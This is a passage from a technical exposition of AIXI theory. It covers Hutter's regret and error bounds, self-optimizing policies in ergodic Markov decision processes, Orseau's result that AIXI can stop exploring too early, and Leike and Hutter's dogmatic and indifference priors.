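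If the agent in OnlyOne reads 17 of the 20 bits of the right action in a manual before it starts, eight candidates remain, so it fails at most seven times instead of a million. The information can come in any form, as long as a program can extract it. Hutter uses a similar argument to show that AIXI can learn from a teacher's examples.

The reply works only if the environment supplies the information. In OnlyOne without a manual, K(μ | h) is still about 19 bits after half a million failures. In HeavenHell, K(μ | h) falls to almost zero after the first step, and the agent makes no further errors, but this is true even in hell, where the informed agent could not earn anything either.

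Hutter's 2009 survey also describes a technical gap in the argument. The argument requires the weight of an environment ν after the history h to be about 2^(−K(ν | h)), just as its prior weight is 2^(−K(ν)), but the weight after h can be much smaller. For example, an environment might first show 20 fair coin flips and then reward only one particular 20-bit action s. Its prior weight is about one in a million. If the flips happen to spell out s, a very short program can describe the environment given this history, so K(ν | h) is close to zero. But every environment that starts with 20 fair coin flips gave the history the same probability, so Bayes' rule does not raise the weight of this one relative to the others.

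Another environment in the class shows 20 coin flips and then rewards whatever string came up. It has a short program and a high prior weight, and after this history it behaves exactly like the first. Counting the two together would give about the right weight. Hutter suspected that the property may hold if one groups essentially equal environments like this. He considered rescuing the property highly important because doing so could turn unusably weak bounds into practical ones.

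Hutter's second reply is to change what counts as a loss. The regret in HeavenHell is m because it is measured against an informed agent that started in the other direction. Hutter proposes instead to follow the agent's own history and count the steps at which the informed agent, in the same situation, would have acted differently. The first action in HeavenHell then counts as one wrong decision. He considers this fairer to an agent that had too little information to decide correctly.

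In Hutter's terminology, an agent learns an environment asymptotically if the expected share of wrong decisions goes to zero. This is possible in both examples. In OnlyOne, an agent that never repeats a failed action makes at most N−1 wrong decisions, and in HeavenHell no decision after the first can be wrong. The two-arm agent with its moving 100-step window does not learn asymptotically if B gives reward 1, because it pulls the wrong lever at every step. Hutter claimed that AIXI with a growing horizon would learn every environment "of relevance" asymptotically, but he did not prove this and acknowledged that strange environments might be exceptions.

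He also considers weighting each wrong decision by the value it loses, so that choices between nearly equal actions hardly matter. In HeavenHell, with the horizon at the end of the agent's life, a wrong first action would have weight m. This would count the whole loss again, so the fairer measure depends on leaving the weighting out.

Finally, a bound may depend on properties of μ other than its complexity. Hutter lists several, such as depending only on the recent past or consisting of independent episodes. Another, which he calls uniformity, requires that ξ's forecasting error for any other action be at most a constant times its error for the action taken. Accurate forecasts for the actions the agent takes then imply accurate forecasts for the alternatives, and with a limited horizon the suitably weighted share of wrong decisions goes to zero. The two-arm problem is not uniform, because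 the forecast for B may be badly wrong even though the forecast for A is exact. Hutter acknowledges that other relevant environments also lack the property. Restricting the class of environments has led to stronger results.

### AIXI as a sequence predictor

Passive environments avoid both obstacles, so one might expect AIXI to do as well there as Solomonoff's predictor. AIXI can be used for prediction if each action is a guess of the next bit of a sequence z, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. The informed agent then makes the same predictions as the informed predictor, whatever the agent's horizon.

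AIXI does not reduce to Solomonoff's predictor in the same way, because its class of environments is not limited to prediction problems. The class also includes environments in which both 0 and 1 are wrong at some step, or in which the reward depends on earlier guesses. If AIXI guesses 0 and gets no reward, that does not establish that 1 was correct. Hutter notes that AIXI would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's predictor if the class contained only passive environments.

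This difference removes a key step from the proof for deterministic sequences. Each mistake by Solomonoff's predictor at least halves the probability of the data because its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. AIXI compares the chance of a reward after guessing 0 with the chance of a reward after guessing 1, and these need not add up to 1. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, for example, AIXI guesses 0, and a failure lowers the probability of its history under ξ by only 2%.

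Hutter derives a weaker bound for a computable sequence z and an agent that looks only one step ahead. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains the full proof, which tracks the total weight of all programs consistent with the history. This weight starts at no more than 1.

One of these programs computes z and outputs reward 1 whenever the guess matches. Its length is K(z) + c, where c is the few bits needed for the comparison, so its weight is α = 2^(−K(z)−c). The observed rewards never rule it out. When the agent guesses wrongly, this program predicts a reward for the other guess, so the programs that predict a reward for that other guess have a total weight of at least α. The agent preferred its own guess, so the programs that predict a reward for its own guess must weigh at least as much. No reward comes, which rules them all out. Each error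 therefore removes at least α from a total that starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so the agent can make at most 1/α = 2^(K(z)+c) errors.

The result establishes that this version of AIXI makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. But for a complexity of 20 bits, even without the constant c, the limit is about a million errors, compared with 20 for Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter wrote that AIXI would not be sufficient for realistic applications if the limit were sharp. He had a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a limit proportional to K(z) exists. His arguments were that the formulas for the two predictors look alike and that he had failed to construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than such a limit would allow.

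In a smaller class of environments, a Bayesian agent with a one-step horizon can learn this slowly. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros, so guessing 0 always earns a reward of 1. Add 1,000 rival environments, each with slightly more weight than the true one. The first rival gives a reward of 1 for guessing 1 at step 1 and nothing at any other time, the second does the same at step 2, and so on. At step 1, guessing 0 earns a reward only in the true environment, and guessing 1 earns one only in the first rival. Because the rival has more weight, the agent guesses 1 and is wrong. This eliminates only the first rival, so the agent makes the same mistake with the second rival at step 2, and continues until it has made 1,000 errors in a row. With the same weight on the true sequence, a Bayesian predictor that considers only sequences would make at most nine errors.

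This class is far from the universal one, so the example does not refute Hutter's expectation. But dominance holds in the class, so for a one-step horizon dominance alone cannot give a limit proportional to K(z). A proof of such a limit would have to use something specific to the universal prior. The result also depends on the horizon, because an agent that looks two steps ahead guesses 0 first, since a success would let it earn a second reward at the next step. Hutter's proof does not cover longer horizons, which AIXI needs for most other problems, and he left that case as a challenge for the future.

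In 2009, Hutter still listed it as an open question whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's predictor. He ranked it eighth in importance and sixth in difficulty among 28 problems. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers later progress in the theory. In their published summary of the book, they mention fast methods for Bayesian updating and approximations of AIXI, but no answer to this question. A summary could easily omit a single bound, so this is only weak evidence that the question remains open.

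## Environments in which a Bayes-optimal agent reaches the best average reward

In HeavenHell, the first action decides all later rewards, and every policy fails in one of the two environments, so the problem is not specific to Bayesian agents. Hutter therefore looked for a relative guarantee, that the Bayes-optimal agent for a class of environments does well if any policy does. He proved one in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002).

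A policy is self-optimizing for a class if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its average reward per step and the informed agent's shrinks to zero as the lifetime m grows. The informed agent's average may keep fluctuating. Hutter's theorem states that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the Bayes-optimal agent for that class is too. The class must be finite or countable, rewards must be bounded, and the prior must give every environment in the class a positive weight. The environments are otherwise unrestricted, so they may be random and may depend on the whole history.

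### The proof

The value of a policy in the mixture ξ is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the prior. The Bayes-optimal agent maximizes this average. It also minimizes average regret under the same weights, because the informed agents' values do not depend on what the learner does.

Suppose another policy has a regret of at most R in every environment of the class. Its weighted average regret is then also at most R, and the Bayes-optimal agent's weighted average regret cannot be higher. Regret is never negative, because no policy has a higher expected reward in μ than the agent that knows μ. One can therefore drop every term of the average except the one for μ:

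w(μ) · regret in μ ≤ Σ(ν) w(ν) · regret in ν ≤ R

Dividing by the weight gives the bound:

regret in μ ≤ R / w(μ)

If R grows more slowly than m, the regret per step goes to zero.

In an infinite class, there may be no useful R that holds for all environments at once, because some may take far longer to learn than others. Hutter therefore splits the class so that finitely many environments carry, say, 99.9% of the prior weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rest can add at most 0.001 per step to the weighted average regret. One of the finitely many environments is the slowest to learn, and a long enough lifetime brings the other policy's regret per step below 0.001 even in that one, so the weighted average is below 0.002. The same argument works for any smaller threshold, so the average goes to zero. The proof gives no rate, because the required lifetime depends on the environments in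 the class.

### What the prior weight costs

The proof resembles the one for dominance, which also drops all terms of a sum except the one for μ. In prediction, however, the weight multiplies a probability, and taking logarithms turns it into a single added term of ln(1/w(μ)). Here the weight multiplies the regret itself, so the bound contains the full factor 1/w(μ). With a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)), the two quantities compare as follows:

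| Complexity K(μ) | 1/w(μ), for acting | ln(1/w(μ)), for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 13.9 |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 69.3 |

Each extra bit of program length doubles the factor in the limit on an agent's regret but adds only 0.69 to the limit on a predictor's total divergence. Changing the universal machine therefore matters far more for an agent. An interpreter of 1,000 bits can multiply the agent's limit by 2^1000, while it adds at most 693 to the predictor's.

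An agent can lose this much in the two-arm problem. Let w again be the prior weight of the possibility that lever B gives 1 rather than 0. A policy that pulls B once and then stays with the better lever has no regret if B gives 1, and otherwise a regret of 0.6, the reward that lever A would have given. Its weighted average regret is 0.6(1−w). If B gives 1, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is therefore at most 0.6(1−w)/w, which is 59.4 for w = 0.01.

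The longest fixed lifetime at which an agent with this prior avoids B is 148 steps. Over that lifetime, the agent loses 0.4 at each step, or 59.2 in total, which is almost the entire limit. With one more step, it pulls B first and has no regret. For w = 2^(−20), the regret can reach about 629,000 at the longest lifetime for which the agent avoids B. Therefore, no general theorem for Bayes-optimal agents can replace the factor 1/w with its logarithm.

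In other classes, the factor makes the limit much too high. In OnlyOne with 2^20 equally weighted actions, trying them in random order has an expected regret of about 524,000 in every environment. Multiplying this by 2^20 gives a limit of about 550 billion on the Bayes-optimal agent's regret, but that agent fails at most 1,048,575 times.

### Classes that allow recovery

The theorem is useful only for classes that have a self-optimizing policy. In such a class, an agent must be able to learn enough about the environment without permanently losing access to its rewards.

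The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which each of several levers gives a reward with its own fixed but unknown probability. A bad pull loses at most one reward and leaves all the levers unchanged. A policy can therefore keep testing the levers at a decreasing rate and otherwise pull the best one so far. Leike's example is to pull a random lever at step t with probability 1/t. This gives only about 14 random pulls in the first million steps, but the number of tests still grows without limit.

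An agent can also recover from mistakes in classification tasks, where it labels a series of independent examples and a wrong label does not change the next one. In sequence prediction, a wrong guess does not affect later symbols either, and the loss bound for prediction already gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem.

In a repeated game, a bad move may lose the current game, but the next one starts afresh. The agent can recover only if the opponent does not punish the move permanently. If one possible opponent punishes an opening move of 0 in all later games and another does the same for a move of 1, the agent faces the same problem as in HeavenHell. Hutter's 2002 article lists repeated games among the classes that have self-optimizing policies, along with environments made up of independent episodes and some in which the agent sees only part of the current state. He left the proofs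 for these to other publications but outlined one for ergodic Markov decision processes, which include bandits and classification tasks as special cases.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the probability of the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The percept is then called a state, because it contains everything relevant about the past. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1.

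For a cleaning robot whose states are the rooms of a house, the process is ergodic if the robot can always get from any room to any other. A staircase that the robot can fall down but not climb makes the process non-ergodic, because no policy can keep visiting both floors. HeavenHell is not ergodic for the same reason.

Some other works define "ergodic" more strictly. Leike calls a process ergodic only if every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time. The robot's house would not be ergodic in this sense, even without stairs, because the robot could stay in one room forever. Leike calls a process "weakly communicating" if some policy connects each pair of states. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to Hutter's condition. This weaker condition is enough for the theorem, which requires only that recovery be possible.

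Hutter shows that ergodic processes have a self-optimizing policy by describing one that acts at random for a test period, uses the results to estimate the probability of each transition between states, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. For a lifetime of m steps, he sets the test period to about m^(2/3). With a million steps, the policy takes random actions for 10,000 of them, which loses at most 1% of the total reward. The errors in its estimates are of order 1/√10,000, or about 1%. A longer test would reduce these errors but lose more reward. The gap in average reward between this policy and the optimal one shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3), so reducing it by a factor of ten requires a lifetime a thousand times as long.

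The policy with a separate test period serves only to prove that self-optimizing behaviour is possible. The theorem then extends the guarantee to the Bayes-optimal agent, which has no such period. If the class of environments is finite, the rate of m^(−1/3) also carries over, apart from a constant factor. Hutter's proof covers countable classes, such as all ergodic processes with rational transition probabilities. He expects most of his results to hold for continuous classes under mild conditions.

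That constant factor can be very large because it includes 1/w(μ) and depends on how hard it is to reach every state by chance. With 20 states, two actions and a smallest non-zero transition probability of 1/2, Hutter's argument guarantees only a one in 4^19 (about 275 billion) chance of reaching a given state within 19 random steps. Even with the constant for the test policy set to 1, which ignores this difficulty, the bound on the average gap takes about 10^24 steps to fall below 0.01 for an environment with weight 2^(−20). For the same weight, the loss bound for prediction guarantees an average gap below 0.01 within about 560,000 steps, regardless of how much the informed predictor loses.

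Ergodicity matters for acting, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that Bayesian predictions converge without any assumption of this kind, provided that the true environment is in the class.

### Hutter's other proposed properties

In his 2003 article, Hutter suggested several further properties of environments that might make guarantees possible for AIXI itself. He called an environment pseudo-passive if the gap between AIXI's total reward and the best possible total becomes negligible as the lifetime grows. This definition restates the goal, so it does not show which environments qualify. Hutter expected passive environments to qualify. The 2002 theorem settles the corresponding question for an agent that uses a mixture over a smaller class of environments, if that class has a self-optimizing policy.

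An environment is forgetful if the influence of the early history on later percepts eventually disappears. This definition excludes HeavenHell. But it doesn't limit how long the disappearance takes, so the effects of a mistake may last longer and longer as the agent ages.

An environment is farsighted if the best current action stops changing once the agent plans far enough ahead. An agent with an unlimited lifetime can then take this limiting action, but that action may be a bad choice. In the holiday example from the first section, the limiting action is always to work.

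Uniformity led only to the limited result described in the previous section. Of the other properties on the list, the Markov property led to a theorem when Hutter combined it with ergodicity. In his 2009 survey, Hutter still listed forgetful, farsighted, uniform and pseudo-passive environments among those where AIXI's behaviour needed analysis.

### One agent over time

The average-reward theorem compares different agents, one for each lifetime m, such as the two-arm agents with 148 and 149 steps. It guarantees that agents with long enough lifetimes do well on average, but it does not describe how a single agent improves as it gets older. Hutter considers this a weakness and proves a second version for discounted rewards, in which a single agent acts forever.

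The second version concerns the value of continuing from the current history, rescaled so that the remaining discount weights add up to 1. If some sequence of policies approaches the best available value in every environment of the class, so does the Bayes-optimal agent, with probability 1. Leike calls this kind of convergence strong asymptotic optimality.

The proof applies the same inequality at every step, using the current weight of μ instead of its prior weight. An unlucky history can lower this weight, which would weaken the bound. But if μ is the true environment, the ratio of the prior weight to the current weight does not increase on average. With probability 1, the ratio therefore converges to a finite value, so the weight of μ does not shrink to zero. By a standard inequality for such processes, the probability that the weight never falls below a hundredth of its initial value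 is at least 99%.

Leike describes the theorem as a source of "great confusion" because it is easy to overlook which histories it refers to. A policy that explores well usually approaches the best value on the histories it generates. If the condition holds only on those histories, the theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal agent would do well after taking over from the policy that explored. The condition must hold on the Bayes-optimal agent's own histories to guarantee that the agent does well by itself. Hutter's article recommends proving the condition for all action histories, since it is hard to know in advance which actions a Bayes-optimal agent will take.

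In an ergodic process, a policy can meet this stronger requirement by ignoring the past and starting a new test period at any time. The test periods must keep getting longer for the estimates to become exact in the limit. Each must also take up only a negligible part of the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps that contain most of the remaining discount weight. The effective horizon must therefore grow without bound, which rules out geometric discounting, where it is the same at every step. It does grow without bound if step k has weight 1/k². At step 100, about half the remaining weight lies in the next 100 steps, and at step 10,000, about half lies in the next 10,000.

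This difference determines whether the two-arm agent ever tries B. With w = 0.01 and a geometric discount factor of 0.99, it never does, even though a bandit is ergodic. With discount weights of 1/k², the possible loss from a single trial shrinks relative to all future rewards as the agent ages, and the agent first pulls B at step 296. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent has lost 0.4 on each of the first 295 steps, or 118 in total, and loses nothing afterwards.

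### Why the theorem does not cover AIXI

AIXI's class contains all computable environments, including the two in HeavenHell. No policy is self-optimizing for both of these, so none is self-optimizing for the whole class. The class therefore fails the theorem's condition, and the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI.

The theorem does not show that AIXI does well in ergodic Markov decision processes, even though those with computable probabilities belong to AIXI's class. AIXI minimizes its average regret over all computable environments, and a policy that explores ergodic processes well may fall into traps elsewhere. Suppose that environments in which this policy loses every reward make up 1% of the prior weight. Its weighted average regret over m steps is then at least 0.01m. If μ has a weight of 2^(−20), dividing by this weight gives an upper bound of more than 10,000m on AIXI's regret in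 μ. This bound is useless because no agent can lose more than m in m steps.

The guarantee therefore requires a separate mixture for each class of environments, whereas prediction needs only one mixture over all computable sources. An agent that is self-optimizing for ergodic processes assigns no weight to environments with traps, and its designer has to know in advance that its environment has none.

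The discounted version is easier to satisfy in environments with traps, because it compares the agent with the best it can still do. After a wrong first action in HeavenHell, the best remaining value is zero, which every agent achieves, so HeavenHell does not rule out this kind of guarantee for AIXI. But Orseau showed that AIXI can stop exploring too early, so it misses even this weaker target in some computable environments. Hutter's theorem then implies that no sequence of policies can meet the condition for all computable environments on the histories AIXI generates.

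Hutter's wording makes the scope of the theorem easy to misread. The 2002 article calls the Bayes-optimal agent a "universal" policy even when its class is finite, and uses the same symbol for it as for AIXI. The 2003 article gives the agent with a general mixture its own symbol. In the 2009 survey, Hutter writes that "a variant of AIXI" is self-optimizing and counts this as support for the claim that AIXI is universally optimal. The variant is a Bayes-optimal agent for a smaller class, and AIXI itself is not self-optimizing. Hutter acknowledges in the same passage that the results are not strong enough to remove all doubts about AIXI's optimality.

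## Why AIXI can stop exploring too early

Because of HeavenHell, no agent can match the informed agent's total reward in every computable environment. A weaker standard compares, at each step, the reward the agent will collect from then on with the most that any agent could still collect from the same position. An irreversible early mistake therefore counts against the agent only at the step where it happens. Some agents meet this standard in every computable environment, but AIXI does not.

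### Two definitions

In his reply to the HeavenHell example, Hutter counted only the wrong decisions AIXI makes along its own history. He claimed that, with a growing horizon, the expected fraction of wrong decisions goes to zero for every problem "of relevance". He first made this claim in 2000 and repeated it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a 2007 book chapter. He thought a proof might be feasible, since theorems of this kind are often not very hard.

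Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, measure lost value instead of wrong actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are rescaled so that the remaining discount weights add up to 1. Let V*(t) be the best value available in the true environment after the agent's history up to step t, and V(t) the value of continuing with the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment of the class,

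V*(t) − V(t) → 0

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap only goes to zero on average:

(1/n) Σ(t ≤ n) [ V*(t) − V(t) ] → 0

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between weak and strong optimality with two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose an agent pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise. It makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal here. But with a discount factor of 0.9, each bad pull lowers the value at that step by 1/30, no matter how late it comes, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

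HeavenHell is not a counterexample to either definition, because after a wrong first action the agent has no better option left. The gap is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, which adds only 0.001 to the average over 1,000 steps.

The definitions of asymptotic optimality are lenient for the same reason. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme example of an agent that kills itself in the first step and receives zero reward from then on. This agent is asymptotically optimal because nothing it could do afterwards would increase its reward. Lattimore and Hutter consider this weakness unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

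The two-arm agent with w = 0.01 fails even this lenient test if lever B gives a reward of 1, because it never tries B. AIXI might still pass if it never stopped exploring.

### An agent that stops after three trials

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayes-optimal agent that explores at first and then stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each value of i, counting from step 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

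If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0 and returns to action 0 after a failure, its expected value is 0.5875, so some exploration is worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues also show that if a trial at step 100 fails, no later trial is worthwhile. They do not work out the best policy, but one can find it by calculating backwards.

A failed trial lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.45, and a successful one raises it to 1. If the agent plans no further trials, a trial is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/11. After a failure at step s, the chance that action 1 will ever pay is 1/(s+3). A failure at step 8 or later therefore ends all exploration. The Bayes-optimal agent makes at most three trials:

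| Step of the trial | Chance that the trial succeeds | Chance, after a failure, that action 1 will ever pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 7 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 106 | 9.2% | 0.9% |

The agent waits between trials because a later trial covers more of the possible starting steps. After the third failure, the chance of success cannot exceed 0.9%, however long the agent waits.

Now suppose that action 1 starts to give a reward of 1 at step 1,000. The agent keeps taking action 0 and collects 1/2 per step, while an informed agent collects 1. The gap stays at 1/2 from then on, so the agent is not even weakly optimal. More patient agents also stop exploring. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stops after its first failure at step 98 or later, if it has not stopped sooner. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same holds from step 998.

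### Orseau's theorem

This small class does not settle the question for AIXI with a growing horizon, which is the case Hutter's claim was about. With discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)), for example, the agent above would never stop trying action 1, because a single trial matters less and less as the agent ages.

Orseau published a refutation of Hutter's conjecture in 2010 and extended it in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the 2010 result is that no Bayes-optimal agent with a static prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. A static prior is fixed by the designer at the start and changes only through Bayes' rule. The 2013 title adds the assumption that some program can compute the agent's horizon.

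According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Two environments from their article show why this makes AIXI fail. In the first, μ, the action "up" always gives 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A long trial is an unbroken run of "down" that covers at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps are enough. With a growing horizon, a long trial takes more steps as the agent ages, and in μ it always loses at least a quarter of the discounted reward the agent could still have earned.

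The argument then runs as follows:

1. AIXI starts a long trial only if it expects the gain to make up for the lost rewards. In μ there is no gain, and at the start of a long trial the true value of AIXI's policy is at most 3/8.
2. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, as shown for all on-policy predictions. Eventually it expects no more than about 3/8 from a policy that starts with a long trial. If it expects about 1/2 from staying with "up", it makes no more long trials after some step T.
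3. The second environment, ν, is identical to μ except that a long trial after step T unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down".
4. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it has the same beliefs and takes the same actions. It never makes the long trial and never learns what the trial would have unlocked.

From any step after T, always choosing "down" has a value of at least 3/4 in ν, because the rewards it gives up at the start carry at most a quarter of the weight. AIXI's value is at most 1/2, so the gap is at least 1/4. ν is computable if the horizon is computable, because its program needs only T and a way to calculate how many steps make up a long trial.

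The second step is the delicate one because AIXI cannot be certain that "up" will keep giving reward, and a full proof has to rule out further long trials caused by this uncertainty. This difficulty does not arise in the small class of Cohen and colleagues, where the agent knows the reward for action 0.

Hutter had limited his claim to relevant problems, but that does not clearly exclude ν. It is a machine that starts to give reward after someone has tried it for long enough, and many real skills and investments work the same way.

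### What other agents can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent can do better than AIXI. They considered all deterministic computable environments and obtained these results for deterministic policies:

| | Geometric discounting | Discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly optimal policy | none | none |
| Weakly optimal policy | exists, but no program can compute one | none |

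The proof for strong optimality uses μ and ν again and works for any computable discount function. If a policy keeps making long trials in μ forever, it loses at least 1/8 of value each time, so the gap between its value and the optimal value does not go to zero. If it makes no more long trials after some step T, the gap in ν is at least 1/4 at every later step. Every deterministic policy therefore fails in μ or ν, whatever prior it uses. The argument requires a fixed step T that can be written into the program for ν. An agent that explores at random moments has no such step, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes a randomized agent with a bounded horizon that achieves strong optimality.

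An agent can keep making long trials and still be weakly optimal, as long as the trials become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter construct such a policy for geometric discounting. The policy uses a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions. If the logarithm is natural, these bursts take up about 100 of the first million steps.

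The true environment always fits the history, so the policy can move down the list only finitely many times and eventually settles on one model. Suppose errors in this model continue to reduce the policy's value on average. Then infinitely many bursts start at steps where acting optimally for the true environment would expose an error within some fixed number of steps. In each of these bursts, the random actions have the same small chance of matching the optimal ones. Eventually a burst succeeds and rules the model out, which contradicts the assumption that the policy had settled on it.

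The policy uses random numbers, but Lattimore and Hutter explain how to replace them with a fixed sequence that is random enough. No program can find the first environment that fits, so the policy is incomputable. Any deterministic policy that a program could compute would also fail, because an environment could run that program and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program picks.

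The guarantee also takes extremely long to take effect. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an average loss of 0.4, the proof relies on a burst in which 23 random actions in a row match the best policy. About one in 8.4 million sufficiently long bursts does so, and the policy needs roughly e^8,400,000 steps to start 8.4 million of them.

Under weights of 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. A trial that significantly affects the agent's weighted reward must therefore last about as long as the agent has already been running, so these trials cannot become rare. To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter use environments where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. In some of them, a run of "down" from some step t to step 2t, after the policy's last such run, unlocks a reward of 1. If a policy makes such runs forever, its average gap is more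 than 1/64 at the end of each one, even if none of them ever unlocks the higher reward. If it stops making them, its gap is at least 1/8 at every late step in the environment where the next run would have unlocked that reward.

A growing horizon helps the agent in ergodic processes, because an adequate test takes up a negligible part of the horizon. But some computable environments reward only tests that last as long as the horizon itself. Lattimore and Hutter expect weakly optimal policies to exist if the horizon grows more slowly than the logarithm of the agent's age, and none to exist if it grows in proportion to age.

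Hutter's 2002 theorem does not imply that AIXI is weakly optimal, because the exploring policy does well only on histories that it generates itself. If that policy took over after a history without long trials, its model could still be wrong. Lattimore and Hutter believed that adding bursts of exploration would make AIXI weakly optimal, and Meulemans and colleagues also describe added exploration as a remedy.

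### Whether stopping is a mistake

Like the two-arm agent, the agent that gives up after three trials makes no error given its beliefs. It assigns a probability of 1/109 to action 1 ever yielding a reward, so a fourth trial would lower its expected value from 0.5 to at most about 0.455. Only someone who knows that action 1 starts to yield rewards at step 1,000 can see the loss. For this reason, Orseau calls AIXI's behaviour suboptimal "in a certain sense" but "still the most rational one".

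AIXI would consider itself right whatever happened, so its own judgment cannot show that it was right to stop exploring. The theorem shows that a universal prior does not guarantee that AIXI explores enough to learn every computable environment. But asymptotic optimality may be the wrong requirement, because it makes the agent keep testing possibilities that it considers very unlikely, however harmful the tests might be. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* recounts that one of its authors wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful at every moment of his life.

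Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment offers no way to keep getting near-maximal reward forever, any strongly optimal agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. *From AGI to ASI* also points out that an agent can explore too much.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of this work, a reader asked why not simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents. The reply was that Bayes-optimality alone determines very little about how much an agent explores, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

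## How far AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior

AIXI's definition does not specify which universal Turing machine sets the weights in its prior. For a predictor, changing the machine adds only a fixed amount to the bound on total error. In 2009, Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the machine too, but he had no proof, and he ranked AIXI's dependence on its parameters last in importance among 28 open problems. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this expectation was wrong. They constructed universal priors under which AIXI follows almost any policy, however poor.

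### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy π, such as always pulling lever A, Leike and Hutter build an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as every action agrees with π. If the agent ever takes a different action, ν gives a reward of 0 from that step on. This environment belongs to AIXI's class because its program needs only π and a way to approximate ξ.

The new prior mixes ν with the original prior ξ in the ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is small and positive. With ε = 0.01, ν has a share of 100/101, or about 99%, and ξ has 1/101. The mixture is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps at least 1/101 of its old weight. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic because AIXI conforms to π, as if to an ideology, to avoid permanent punishment.

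These two shares stay fixed while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept and Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both shares by the same factor. Evidence still shifts weight among the ordinary environments inside ξ, and the predictions of ν shift with them. The agent therefore learns to predict the results of following π, but it remains 99% sure that any other action leads to permanent zero reward.

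To compare the two options, let values lie between 0 and 1, and let v be the value under ξ of continuing with π from the current history. Both parts of the mixture agree about π, so following it is worth at least

(100/101) · v + (1/101) · v = v

After any other action, ν gives nothing and ξ can promise at most the maximum, so deviating is worth at most

(100/101) · 0 + (1/101) · 1 ≈ 0.0099

If v is above 0.01, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one, so AIXI departs from π only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

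Suppose that lever A always gives 0.02, lever B always gives 1, and π always pulls A. Once AIXI has learned what A gives, it values A at about 0.02 and everything else at less than 0.01, so it never tries B and loses 0.98 at every step. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because under the dogmatic prior the punishment AIXI expects lasts as long as the possible gain. The earlier two-arm agent, by contrast, did try B when its lifetime was long enough. A dogmatic prior can prevent AIXI from exploring even once, whereas Orseau's theorem concerns an agent that eventually stops exploring.

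A small enough ε makes AIXI copy π for any chosen number of steps k, in every environment. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and v is positive after each of them because ξ always gives some probability to an environment that gives reward from then on. So ε can be set below the smallest of these values of v. Rewards after step k count for little if k is large, so some universal prior brings AIXI's value within any chosen margin of π's, in all environments at once. For an agent with a finite lifetime the match is exact, because every deterministic policy is the only Bayes-optimal one under some universal prior.

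### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction is a single prior under which all policies are equally good over a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key. It flips the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1, then runs the rest of the program on the altered actions as the original machine would.

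All keys of length m are equally likely. With m = 2, the four possible keys turn the planned actions 01 into 01, 00, 11 and 10. They turn 11 into the same four sequences in a different order. Averaged over the keys, every plan leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

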